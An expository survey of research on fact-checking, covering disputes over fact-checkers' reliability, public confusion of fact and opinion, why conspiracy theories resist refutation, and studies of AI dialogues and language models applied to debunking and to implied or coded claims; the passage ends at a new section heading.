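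A later example gives their argument some support. In PolitiFact's check of Donald Trump's remark about manufacturing jobs, which Guo and colleagues reproduce, one "false" rating covered a figure for Trump, a figure for Obama and Biden, and the suggestion that presidents bring jobs back. The figure for Obama and Biden depends on leaving out the Great Recession. PolitiFact called that the fairest comparison if the pandemic losses under Trump are left out too. A critic could defend another starting date, but Trump's figure for jobs gained during his own presidency would still be about 250,000 too high. A single rating can't show that some of the remark was open to interpretation and some was wrong.

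Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had repeated the selection effects they criticised by drawing examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also objected that they generalised from anecdotes without counting how often the problems occurred, and presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. Amazeen argued that fact-checking has an important role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception. Lee and colleagues later compared Snopes and PolitiFact and found one real contradiction among 749 matched claims, which also suggests that verdicts are consistent.

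In the rejoinder *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered that agreement does not prove accuracy, since fact-checkers with the same political biases would also agree. Uscinski added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about contested causes. The point about agreement is correct, though the possibility of shared bias is not evidence that it exists. The point also applies to annotators, since a high kappa shows only that they drew the line in the same place, which may be the wrong one.

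Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, extend the criticism to researchers who rely on fact-checkers' verdicts. They write that fact-checkers often disagree, and that their agreement may reflect shared biases as much as truth. Both criticisms may hold for different claims, but together they mean that no pattern of verdicts could count in fact-checkers' favour. A better test would compare verdicts with later evidence that fact-checkers had no part in producing, such as revised official statistics. It is easier to accept the paper's practical advice that researchers who have not established that a claim is false should describe it in other terms, for example as disputed by fact-checkers.

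Amazeen and Uscinski are partly arguing about different statements. Amazeen's case is strongest for plain falsehoods, and Uscinski's is strongest for forecasts and disputed causes. Forecasts and causal claims are common enough to matter. In Full Fact's television sample, predictions and statements about correlation or causation made up more than a third of the sentences that count as claims under the broad merger.

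Critics still make this complaint. AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles never defines "fact". It also objects to an August 2025 FactCheck.org headline that said there was "no evidence" for Trump's claims of "rigged" or "phony" job numbers, arguing that nobody can search all existing information. This second objection seems too strict. Most readers would understand "no evidence" to mean that neither the speaker nor the fact-checker had produced any, although some may wrongly take it to mean that the claim is false.

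Suomalainen, Nykänen and colleagues, in *Fact-Checking in Journalism*, examine whether criticisms of fact-checking are valid and trace the problems partly to how fact-checkers handle causal relations. They propose addressing these problems through rigour, presentation and audience engagement. They also want fact-checkers to be open about the subjective elements in their work, particularly when developing AI systems that could replicate their biases.

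### How well do readers tell fact from opinion?

Readers also need to distinguish factual claims from opinions to benefit from a fact check. Someone who thinks the unemployment rate is a matter of opinion can dismiss a correction as a difference of opinion. The distinction also matters to developers who recruit members of the public to label sentences.

In March 2019, Mettler and Mondak asked 2,500 Americans to sort twelve statements into fact and opinion, and compared the results with guessing. On average, respondents classified 60% correctly, against the 50% expected by chance. Almost half (45.7%) got six or fewer right, which is no better than chance but doesn't mean they all guessed. If everyone had guessed, about 61% would have scored six or less, so the sample as a whole had some ability to tell fact from opinion, though not much.

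Respondents did worst on "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old". This is a factual statement, because evidence can show that it is false, but only 26% classed it as one. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people called it an opinion because they thought those who believe it are wrong but entitled to their view.

Europeans had similar difficulties. Goldberg and Marquart (2025), in *That's just, like, your opinion*, analysed a 2019 survey of 6,643 people in ten EU countries, who on average classified 3.39 of six statements correctly. Only 42% recognised "Climate change is one of the biggest challenges for the EU today" as an opinion. It may be unfair to call all the others mistaken, since the sentence is similar in form to the one about MIT, which Ni and colleagues accept as checkable. But hard cases can't explain all the errors, since 30% of people in the American survey did not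 class Barack Obama's birthplace as a matter of fact.

Partisanship also affects how people classify statements. In Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to call a statement factual if it favoured their side, although majorities of both parties classified nearly all the statements correctly. Mettler and Mondak found that people made this kind of partisan error more often if they felt much warmer towards their own party's politicians than towards the other party's. Education and political knowledge reduced other errors but did little to reduce partisan ones.

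Some of these answers may be insincere. Graham and Yair suspected that respondents used the fact-or-opinion question to express what they thought of the statement itself, and tested this in four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel (*Less Partisan but No More Competent*, 2025). They first asked the treatment groups whether they agreed with the statement or thought it accurate, and only then whether it was fact or opinion. This shrank the gap between political camps in all four experiments, significantly so in three. They estimate that insincere answers inflate the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 15 or 16 in an American survey and about 13 in an Israeli one.

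But accuracy did not improve. Some people who had knowingly given a wrong answer to make a political point now gave the right one. Others had been right only because the correct answer suited their side, and they now got it wrong. So the public is less partisan than earlier surveys suggested, but just as poor at the task.

Goldberg and Marquart found no effect of left-right position, perhaps because views on the EU do not divide neatly into left and right. But people did seem to dismiss unwelcome facts as opinions. All three factual statements in the survey were true, yet only 25% of those who misclassified one as an opinion agreed with it, compared with 54% for real opinions. The one follow-up question respondents answered depended on how they had classified the statement, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

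Untrained annotators are likely to produce both careless and partisan labels. Majority voting removes many careless errors, but it can preserve partisan ones if most annotators lean the same way. Training may help annotators recognise checkable statements. Goldberg and Marquart cite an Argentinian study in which a 15-minute online exercise, with examples and explanations, made people significantly better at this.

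## Why can some conspiracy theories be neither proved nor debunked?

A statement can be factual and still be almost impossible to check. Conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret, malevolent plots of powerful people, are often like this. Some turn out to be true. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, cites Watergate, the break-in scandal that President Richard Nixon tried to cover up, and the Iran-Contra affair, in which Oliver North and others secretly got round Congress's ban on funding Nicaraguan rebels. Other theories are never confirmed, but no investigation disproves them either.

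Keeley's main case is the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, which killed 168 people. Juries convicted Timothy McVeigh, a former soldier, and his associate Terry Nichols. According to a popular theory, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (BATF) were watching the bombers and hoped to make a spectacular last-minute arrest, but lost track of them. The theory claims that the agents then hid their failure by letting McVeigh, who had played only a small part, take the blame.

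A fact-checker who investigates a conspiracy theory can run into four obstacles. Believers may explain away any evidence against it, the evidence that would prove it may be secret, the accusation may be too vague to test, or the story may change when somebody challenges it. These obstacles often occur together, but they need different responses. For example, a fact-checker can ask a vague speaker for details, but that doesn't help when the evidence is secret.

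### When contrary evidence becomes part of the plot

The FBI and other agencies investigated the bombing and reported no BATF plot. A believer can reply that these agencies must have joined the cover-up, along with any reporters who learned the truth and kept quiet. A theory is self-sealing if its believers count the evidence against it as part of the cover-up.

This reply is less absurd than it sounds because, as Keeley points out, neutrinos do not try to avoid detection by physicists, but someone investigating a plot may face powerful people who want the investigation to fail. Nixon and North both misled investigators for a time, and anyone who had dropped their suspicions at the first contrary report would have been wrong. Keeley therefore rejects the common complaint that these theories are flawed because they are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible evidence could count against them.

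Keeley even writes that contrary and missing evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" such theories. That goes too far, as a calculation with Bayes' rule shows. The rule gives the probability of a theory after a new piece of evidence:

P(theory | evidence) = P(theory) × P(evidence | theory) / P(evidence)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an agency is guilty of a plot. An official report then exonerates it. The reader believes that such a report would exonerate an innocent agency with probability 0.9 and a guilty one with probability 0.3. The probability of the plot should then fall to

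(0.10 × 0.3) / (0.10 × 0.3 + 0.90 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.84 = 3.6%.

A believer may object that the plotters controlled the report. Suppose that, if there was a plot, there is a 30% chance that they did, and that a report they controlled would exonerate the agency with probability 0.9. This sealed version of the theory starts with a probability of 3% (0.10 × 0.30), and the open version, in which the report is independent, starts at 7%. To keep the overall probability that a report exonerates a guilty agency at 0.3, an independent report must do so only about 4% of the time. The table shows the expected results in 1,000 such situations.

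| | Situations | Report exonerates the agency | Probability before the report | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plot | 900 | 810 | 90% | 96.4% |
| Plot, independent report | 70 | 3 | 7% | 0.4% |
| Plot, controlled report | 30 | 27 | 3% | 3.2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 100% | 100% |

The report nearly eliminates the open version and makes the sealed version slightly more likely. But the sealed version is still 30 times less likely than innocence, as it was before the report, because an exonerating report is equally likely in both cases. More reports from the same source would not change that ratio if the plotters controlled them all, so in this sense nobody can debunk the sealed version. However, it was improbable from the start, and the report provides no reason to prefer it to innocence.

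A believer may feel vindicated by the same numbers. Someone who takes the plot for granted looks only at the two rows with a plot, where the probability that the plotters controlled the report rises from 30% to 90%. The report then looks like strong evidence of a cover-up, but only because the believer has ignored the 810 situations in which an honest report cleared an innocent agency.

Keeley's own objection is that these theories require more and more distrust, because believers have to add each institution that fails to find the plot to the list of plotters. Suppose that a second organisation also exonerates the agency, with the same probabilities as before, and that controlling one report does not make it easier to control the other. The version in which the plotters control both reports starts with a probability of only 0.9%, and the probability of any plot falls to 1.2%. It would fall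 less if the same people could easily control both organisations, so two reports from the same ministry are weaker evidence against a plot than one from the ministry and one from a hostile newspaper.

If this distrust goes far enough, it leaves believers with no grounds for believing anything else. Keeley's example is Holocaust denial. A conspiracy that could fake the deaths of six million people could fake any other historical event, so a denier has no good reason to accept that Franklin Roosevelt was president. But Keeley does not explain how much distrust is too much, which must depend on the institutions. In a country where one party runs the police, the courts and the newspapers, 30% may be far too low an estimate of the chance that the plotters control the report.

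### Secret evidence and vague accusations

Even people willing to accept contrary evidence may be unable to get the evidence that matters. The documents may be classified, and the only witnesses may be the plotters. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) notes that a leak from a conspirator would be good evidence for a theory, but that few people admit to taking part in a conspiracy. Some believers reply that a successful conspiracy would have no leaks.

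The absence of leaks does count against a theory if people have looked for them and found none. It counts more heavily when the alleged plot is ambitious, because it is hard to get many people to cooperate on a long and complicated project, let alone in secret. Keeley applies this argument to the Oklahoma City bombing, saying that some BATF agent would probably have told a reporter, or at least a lover or relative, out of guilt or self-interest.

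This argument is much weaker for small plots, because two officials who destroy one document may leave nothing to find. It is also hard to estimate how often large plots stay secret, because the historical record contains only those that were exposed. A fact-checker can therefore say that a vast plot with no leaks is unlikely, but can't reliably calculate how unlikely.

Secrecy can also be temporary. An outsider could not have confirmed the full story of Watergate at the start, but the reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein exposed it with the help of a source they called "Deep Throat". A theory that nobody can check now may become checkable when a witness talks or an archive opens. Until then, it is more accurate to call the theory unproven than false.

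A conspiracy theory can also be hard to check because it is vague. Two theories listed in Keeley's article show the difference. One is that carmakers, rubber manufacturers and oil companies colluded with Los Angeles officials in the 1930s and 1940s to dismantle the city's streetcar system. Whether or not this is true, a historian knows whose records to search. The other is that a small group controls "significant aspects" of the world economy, whether that group is the Freemasons, the Trilateral Commission (a private group for discussing international policy) or a secret organisation of Jewish bankers. This theory includes no meeting, decision or date, so there is nothing to look up. Clearing one of the three groups would still leave the other two under suspicion.

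A writer can also insinuate an accusation without making one, by listing oddities. Jim Keith's book on the Oklahoma City bombing raises doubts about the official account without endorsing an alternative. For example, Keith finds it suspicious that McVeigh fled in a car without licence plates. Keeley replies that even the best possible theory would leave some reported facts unexplained, because some of them are wrong. The alternatives also have loose ends, as 1000-Word Philosophy points out, so they rarely explain more than the official account does.

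### Stories that change

If a fact-checker refutes one version of a theory, its supporters can switch to another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the laboratory leak theories were mostly about the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In later versions, the virus came from a laboratory in Winnipeg, Canada, or the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, and a fact-checker would need mostly new evidence to check each one.

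Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) cite this example in *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* and investigate whether claims that change also last longer. They collected 446,829 English-language posts about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, published on Twitter (now X) between January 2020 and November 2022. Software grouped posts with similar meanings, so that each group represented one claim that a single fact check could in principle address. The researchers measured a claim's lifespan from its first post to its last, and considered the claim dead after 30 days without a new post.

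They then took the claims that survived beyond 24 hours and measured how far the wording had drifted from the original post in that time. Claims whose wording had drifted lasted 27% longer than claims that spread without any drift, but drift below the median gave no significant advantage. They controlled for the early number of posts, likes, retweets and users, and for the users' follower counts.

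Claims also lasted longer when the story changed, by 68% if the alleged action changed, 46% if the culprit did and 40% if the target did. In one pair of posts about child trafficking, the first accused the national media of pretending that it did not exist, and the second accused the Democratic Party of using it as a cover. Cheng and colleagues read a sample of long-lived claims and found that users often simplified them or adapted them to their own opinions. For instance, a post about what other people believed could turn into a flat assertion of the "biggest hoax in history".

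The figures for changes in the story are weaker evidence than the 27%. Those changes could happen at any time, and a claim that circulates for a year has more opportunity to change than one that disappears within a week. Some of the change may therefore be a result of the claim's long life rather than a cause of it. The 27% avoids most of this problem because it counts only drift on the first day. It is still a correlation, since a fascinating subject may attract both more varied posts and more lasting interest.

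The study also provides little evidence about how believers react to a fact check. It did not compare posts from before and after a debunking, and it would have counted a claim that changed enough to need a new fact check as a new claim. The move from Wuhan to Winnipeg might therefore not show up as a change. Cheng and colleagues recommend that fact-checkers concentrate on the core claim that the variants share, possibly using software that splits posts into simple statements. That would help if the variants share a claim, such as that the virus came from a laboratory, but not if they share only a distrust of the authorities.

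### Is there something wrong with conspiracy theories as such?

Many conspiracy theories are hard to test, and philosophers disagree about whether fact-checkers could reasonably save time by treating them all as false until somebody proves otherwise. Dentith and Keeley, in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, trace the modern debate to a short passage in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that to explain a social event is to find the people who "planned and conspired to bring it about". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Popper accepted that conspiracies occur but thought that few succeed, because things seldom turn out exactly as people intend. He wanted social scientists to explain the unintended consequences.

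Popper's critics concede that he was right to reject the view that conspiracies explain everything, but say that nobody holds it. *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* (Pigden, 1995) argues that a person can believe in many particular plots without believing that plots explain everything. Even a politician who sees conspiracies everywhere expects some of them to fail, or organising a counterplot would be pointless. History is full of plots, including several against Elizabeth I. Blaming events on blunders, the usual alternative, doesn't exclude conspiracies, because many blunders, including Watergate, are conspiracies that went wrong.

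Pigden also shows how the label "conspiracy theory" can protect people in power. During a court case over *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, the lawyer Malcolm Turnbull questioned Sir Robert Armstrong, Britain's most senior civil servant. Turnbull suggested that the government had let a friendly writer publish an earlier book about the security service so that an embarrassing affair would come out in a safe form. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and said it was untrue. Pigden thinks Turnbull was probably right, and that Armstrong's answer sounded convincing only because people assume conspiracy theories are false.

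*Pigden Revisited, or In Defence of Popper's Critique of the Conspiracy Theory* (2022) replies that Popper was never criticising belief in conspiracy theories in the usual modern sense. That may clear Popper of making a bad argument, but on either reading, his passage gives no reason to think that a particular theory, such as the BATF theory, is false.

Keeley looked for a definition that would separate unwarranted conspiracy theories from the rest but did not find one. The unwarranted theories typically contradict an official account, allege evil intentions, connect seemingly unrelated events, involve well-guarded secrets and rely on facts that the official account leaves out or cannot explain. But Watergate and Iran-Contra fit this description too. In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, Dentith (2017) finds that the way conspiracy theories use evidence does not by itself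 justify general scepticism about them. Dentith argues that because real conspiracies occur, people should judge each theory on its merits, and will sometimes find that belief is justified.

Philosophers call this case-by-case approach particularism. Its opponents, the generalists, think that people can also assess conspiracy theories as a class. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, defends generalism but acknowledges that particularism is the dominant view among philosophers. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, argue that the dispute in its current form is only about words. Particularists are right if "conspiracy theory" means any theory about a conspiracy, since that includes Watergate, and generalists are right if the term covers only the disreputable theories.

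For fact-checkers, the disagreement mainly affects how probable they consider a theory before they look at the evidence. A particularist might give a theory 10% because the agency has lied before, while a generalist might give it 1% because most theories of its type have been false. The exonerating report in the example above should lower both estimates for the same reason, to 3.6% and 0.3%. The poor record of similar theories may be a good reason to check something else first, but it can't support a published verdict of "false", which needs evidence about the theory in question.

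### Refuting a claim without a contradicting document

Fact-checkers also often lack decisive evidence on claims that involve no conspiracy. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) analysed 100 false or mostly false claims that PolitiFact or Snopes had checked. They set aside 25 that depended on things such as manipulated images or scam websites, and read the articles on the other 75 to see how the journalists had refuted each claim.

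| What the fact-checkers mainly relied on | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that undermined the reasoning or misreading behind the claim | 35 | 46.7% |
| Evidence that directly contradicted the claim | 20 | 26.7% |
| Proof that the claim came from an unreliable source, such as a satirical article | 14 | 18.7% |
| The absence of any trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 | 6.7% |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1.3% |

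Fact-checkers refuted only about a quarter of the claims with direct counter-evidence. One was that Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, was never asked about the coronavirus, and an interview transcript was enough to refute it. But there was probably no document that contradicted the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine, because nobody had any reason to publish a statement that vaccine production would spare sharks. The fact-checkers instead worked out that people believed the claim because they wrongly assumed the vaccines contained squalene, a substance that manufacturers obtain from sharks.

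A claim that looks easy to check may still lack direct counter-evidence. Official statistics should settle whether 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate, but no comparable figures existed. The fact-checkers traced the number to a ten-year-old report from USAID, the American aid agency, and rejected the claim because its source was out of date. This shows that the speaker had no good basis for the figure, but not that the figure was wrong.

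This matters for software because most automated systems of the time took only the text of a claim and searched for documents that supported or contradicted it. With the shark claim, such a system might find an accurate article about squalene, but it could not use the article without information linking squalene to the claim, and the claim's text does not mention squalene. Glockner and colleagues describe this as a circular problem. The system cannot recognise the true story behind a claim until it has established that the claim is false, and it needs the true story to establish that. People get around this by going back to the original post, following its links and asking the speaker how they know.

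Test scores can hide the problem. MultiFC, a large dataset, pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google search results. Glockner and colleagues found that for 69.7% of its 16,244 false or misleading claims, the search results included material from fact checks or other pages that already discussed whether the claim was true. They then trained a language model to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results alone. It chose the right rating for 59% of the claims with such material and 23% of those without. The model had largely learned to find verdicts that others had already reached, which doesn't help with a new rumour.

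With only 75 claims in the sample, the true share with direct counter-evidence could be anywhere from 18% to 38%. The researchers also had to choose one main method for articles that used several, although in a pilot two of them agreed on nine claims out of ten. The sample contains only claims that two American organisations chose to check and were able to rate. Theories that fact-checkers could not rate are probably missing, so direct counter-evidence may be even rarer among conspiracy theories as a whole. Newer language models can search the web and reason about where a claim came from, which makes the circular problem less severe, but they still need access to the original context.

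Often the best a fact-checker can do about a conspiracy theory is undermine the reasons for believing it. If believers in the BATF plot rely on early news reports that the agency had a warning, a journalist can try to find out where those reports came from. Showing that the reports were mistaken would remove a reason to believe in the plot, but would not prove that there was no plot.

### Do believers respond to evidence?

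Experiments with AI suggest that undermining believers' reasons is worthwhile, because many of them change their minds at least a little instead of explaining everything away. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI model restated the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). They rated it again after discussing it with an AI that presented evidence against it.

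In the first experiment, with 1,290 participants, this conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. The effect did not detectably change when the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or roughly halved the length of the AI's replies. The only variation that clearly weakened it was telling the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, which lowered belief by just 3.8 points. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling.

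The second experiment had 903 participants and a control group that talked to the AI about an unrelated subject. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single message tailored to the participant's theory lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not depend on a conversation.

Participants had already told the AI why they believed the theory, so it could attack their reasons even if nothing contradicted the theory directly. This gave it an advantage over the software that Glockner and colleagues examined. Some of its arguments were close to Keeley's, for example that thousands of people would have had to keep quiet for 50 years if the moon landings were fake. Belief fell further in conversations where a larger share of the AI's statements were inferences of this type, by about 1.5 points for every additional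 10 percentage points. However, the researchers did not assign these arguments at random, and the link was not significant when they used the number of these arguments rather than their share.

Costello and colleagues also had a language model with web access judge how true each theory was. It labelled only 3.1% of the beliefs in the first experiment and 1.1% in the second as too vague to check, a total of 50 people. This might suggest that uncheckable theories are rare, but there are several reasons for caution:

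- Participants had to name a specific theory to take part. The first experiment excluded 1,828 people whose answers did not describe a conspiracy belief. Many of them probably had none, but anyone with only a vague feeling that the authorities were hiding something would have been excluded too.
- The model judged the one-sentence restatement, not the participant's own words. Another AI model had written that sentence and may have made a woolly suspicion sound more precise.
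- Language models did all this coding, and a human fact-checker might draw the line elsewhere.
- Vagueness is only one of the four obstacles. The theory that aliens crashed at Roswell in 1947 and the US government hid the wreckage is quite specific, but its supporters can still say that the evidence is secret.

Most participants also kept believing. In the second experiment, the average rating after the conversation was still 65.9. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. Paid online surveys may not reach the most committed believers. But belief also fell among the most certain participants, and in earlier experiments with the same method, the effect was still there two months later. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that conspiracy believers in general are immune to evidence.

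A fall in belief does not show that a theory is false. The AI argued against every theory participants named, including the 7.5% in the first experiment and 10.4% in the second that the language model rated as plausible or mostly true. Reassuringly, the effect was somewhat larger for theories it rated as false. But an AI given the same instructions in 1972 might also have persuaded some people to drop their correct suspicion that Nixon was involved in Watergate.

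### Theories about events that are still unfolding

Researchers have studied the moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy for decades, so an AI model has plenty of evidence to draw on against conspiracy theories about them. In the first days after an event, there may be almost no such evidence. Within a week of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it. The gunman had left no manifesto and few clues to his motives, so nobody could offer a well-supported alternative explanation.

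In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, one with 472 people between 3 and 11 days after that attack and one with 1,042 people about a week after the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Some discussed these views with an AI that tried to change their minds, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest talked to the AI about something else.

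Compared with the unrelated conversation, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 6.95 points in the Trump experiment and 7.48 points in the Kirk experiment. This effect is smaller than for older theories, but the AI had much less information to draw on. The debunking conversation also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so the facts alone do not account for the whole effect.

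With so little known about the Trump gunman, the AI used less factual and logical rebuttal than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution while facts were missing, asked people what would change their minds and directed them to reliable sources. In one reply, it distinguished between a lack of complete transparency and a deliberate cover-up. These arguments do not refute a theory, but they are reasonable when neither side has much evidence, and a fact-checker could use them on the first day. They apply equally to the official account. After the Trump attack, the conversation did not significantly increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there was hardly any official explanation yet.

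It is less clear whether the conversations made people more cautious about later events. Two months after the first attack, police caught another gunman on Trump's property. People who had discussed the first attack with the debunking AI were less likely than the others to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked participants about a deadly attack on a church in Michigan and found no significant difference in conspiracy beliefs about it (0.5 points on a 100-point scale). The same participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events, but that result was barely statistically significant.

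## Why do many harmful comments contain nothing to check?

Much harmful speech gives no account of what happened, whereas even a vague conspiracy theory gives some. Other harmful speech uses only accurate statements to lead readers to a false conclusion. Rating either kind true or false does little to counter it, because speech can be harmful without being false.

### True statements that do harm

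In a *Science* study covered in 2024 by CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota, Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated how much harm accurate posts can do. They surveyed thousands of people about how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories affected their intention to get vaccinated, then used the answers to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the United States between January and March 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged links that made vaccines look dangerous lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged ones.

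More than 50 million people saw a single *Chicago Tribune* story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", which added that a federal agency was investigating why. That is over six times the views of all the flagged content combined. Allen's figures are extrapolated from what people said about headlines, so they don't measure how many people skipped a vaccination. But most of the 46-fold gap comes from the difference in views, so a moderate error in the survey would not close it.

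Some people deliberately use facts to hurt others. *Misinformation as a harm* mentions an established term for this, "mal-information". A journalist's home address posted under an angry thread does more harm if it is correct.

Other harmful messages make no factual claim. Calling a minority "vermin" is an insult and "you'll regret this" is a threat, so a fact-checker has nothing to look up in either. The same is true of calls to action, such as the white-supremacist forum post that Ocampo and colleagues quote. Automated fact-checking usually discards these messages early. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga list "harmful claims" among the things that software can prioritise, but define them as verifiable claims that harm society. A program that first discards everything unverifiable will never assess how harmful the discarded messages are.

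### Ways to imply a claim without stating it

A speaker can also spread an accusation without having to defend it, for example by asking leading questions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of biased techniques in the news, gives a string of questions about a politician that includes "Is he a socialist? Does he hate America?" These imply that he is a socialist who hates his country, but the questioner can reply that they were just asking. Rhetorical questions have the same grammar as sincere ones, as *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024) points out, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether the speaker wants an answer.

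A question can also take a claim for granted. Anyone who asks how to protect themselves from 5G radiation implies that 5G mobile networks are dangerous. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) collected 222 social media messages that relied on 58 false claims taken from the fact-checking site Snopes. Fact-checkers can check unstated claims like these, but no document could settle whether a politician hates America.

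Innuendo puts accurate facts side by side and leaves the reader to connect them. Whatever its author intended, the *Tribune* headline implies that the vaccine killed the doctor. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a study of misleading messages, describes a post that gave accurate figures for changes in American poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, but too little context about the pandemic and its temporary relief programmes. The post implied that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it.

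With sarcasm, the literal meaning is the opposite of the implied claim. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, includes the remark that Iran's nuclear agreement was "such a great deal that we're still searching for its results". The implied claim is that the agreement achieved nothing.

Coded terms, known as dog whistles, mean one thing to insiders and another to everyone else. For example, some readers may take a post saying that "globalists" own the newspapers to mean that Jews own them, while others see a complaint about multinational companies. One glossary of dog whistles has 300 entries, according to *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' private vocabulary.

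Jokes and memes can imply a claim through a picture. A Ukrainian fact-checker interviewed for *Misinformation as a harm* described a fake image of the boxer Mike Tyson in a T-shirt with an anti-vaccination emblem. The image implies that Tyson opposes vaccination, but anyone who shares it can say it was only a joke.

Leaving a claim unstated may also make it more persuasive. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) cites research on Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly did not object when slogans implied that the Left would bring in property taxes or open the borders, but they objected at once to pilot versions that said so openly.

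### Is the implied claim really the speaker's?

A fact-checker has to write down an implied claim before checking it, and the speaker may then deny having meant it. Pastor and Oostdijk warn that anyone who fills in another person's argument risks creating a straw man, a distorted version that is easier to refute.

They tried to reduce this risk with a strict procedure. Five annotators looked for unstated premises or conclusions in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. They had to name the pattern of argument and write out the missing parts until the premises logically entailed the conclusion. One tweet attacks someone for mandating what it calls a useless vaccine and ends with "you should go to jail". The pattern is an argument from moral judgement, and the missing premise is that imposing the mandate was morally wrong.

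Logic alone cannot identify the right missing premise, because any argument becomes valid if one adds "if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion". Naming the argument's pattern narrows the choice but still leaves much to interpretation. The annotators' agreement on whether a tweet contained such an argument at all reached an alpha of only 0.516. Writing out the missing premise also doesn't always help a fact-checker. In the tweet about the mandate, the hidden premise is a moral judgement, and the tweet already states the claim that evidence can test, that the vaccine is useless.

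Hateful posts raise the same problem. In *ParsHate*, about 16% of tweets with implicit hate needed more than a majority vote to settle their label, compared with 6% of those with explicit hate. Annotators in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) disagreed about a comment that used an anti-gay slur in connection with Pride month. It could be abuse or a gay person's joke about themselves, and there was no way to tell which without knowing who wrote it.

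Sometimes readers disagree because their experiences differ. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a collection of posts that seem to express a policy concern or a cultural observation, but that members of the targeted group would plausibly understand differently. A remark that a neighbourhood "isn't what it was" might be one. If the annotators all come from outside the group, they may agree and still miss what the post conveys to the people it is about.

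A fact-checker can avoid some of these disputes by making a claim about readers instead of the speaker. "This headline may lead people to think that the vaccine killed the doctor" is easier to defend than "the newspaper claimed that the vaccine killed the doctor", and a survey could test whether the headline has that effect.

### How well do language models recover implied claims?

Yi tested five language models on 2,216 messages that fact-checkers had examined. Yi gave the models the claim, its source and a short description of the context, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. When asked what conclusion a reader would probably draw, the models fully matched the reference answer in 84–97% of cases.

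The five models were much worse at identifying what made a message misleading, such as an omission or an unsupported inference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached an average F1 of 0.52 across the categories. The models did even worse at recognising that a message was not misleading, with an F1 of 0.39 for Claude Fable 5 and between 0.03 and 0.18 for the other four. Only 63 messages were clearly in this group, so the scores are imprecise. But if they are roughly right, most of these models would be unreliable on ordinary political speech, because they would often label honest messages as misleading.

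The 84–97% scores also call for some caution, because the reference answers did not come from a survey of readers. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, extracted the evidence, and a model drafted the labels, which people then checked and corrected. The high scores therefore show that the models' answers usually match a partly automated guess about what readers conclude, and real readers may conclude something else.

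Results for coded and hateful language are more modest. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), GPT-5.4 was 84% accurate at judging whether a Chinese text contained coded language, but found only about 62% of the coded passages. It must also interpret the passages it finds, and such interpretations can differ widely. In *SMARTER* (2025), the same post about diversity was interpreted as containing nothing derogatory in one model-written explanation and as a coded attack on people of colour in another.

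### From single posts to narratives

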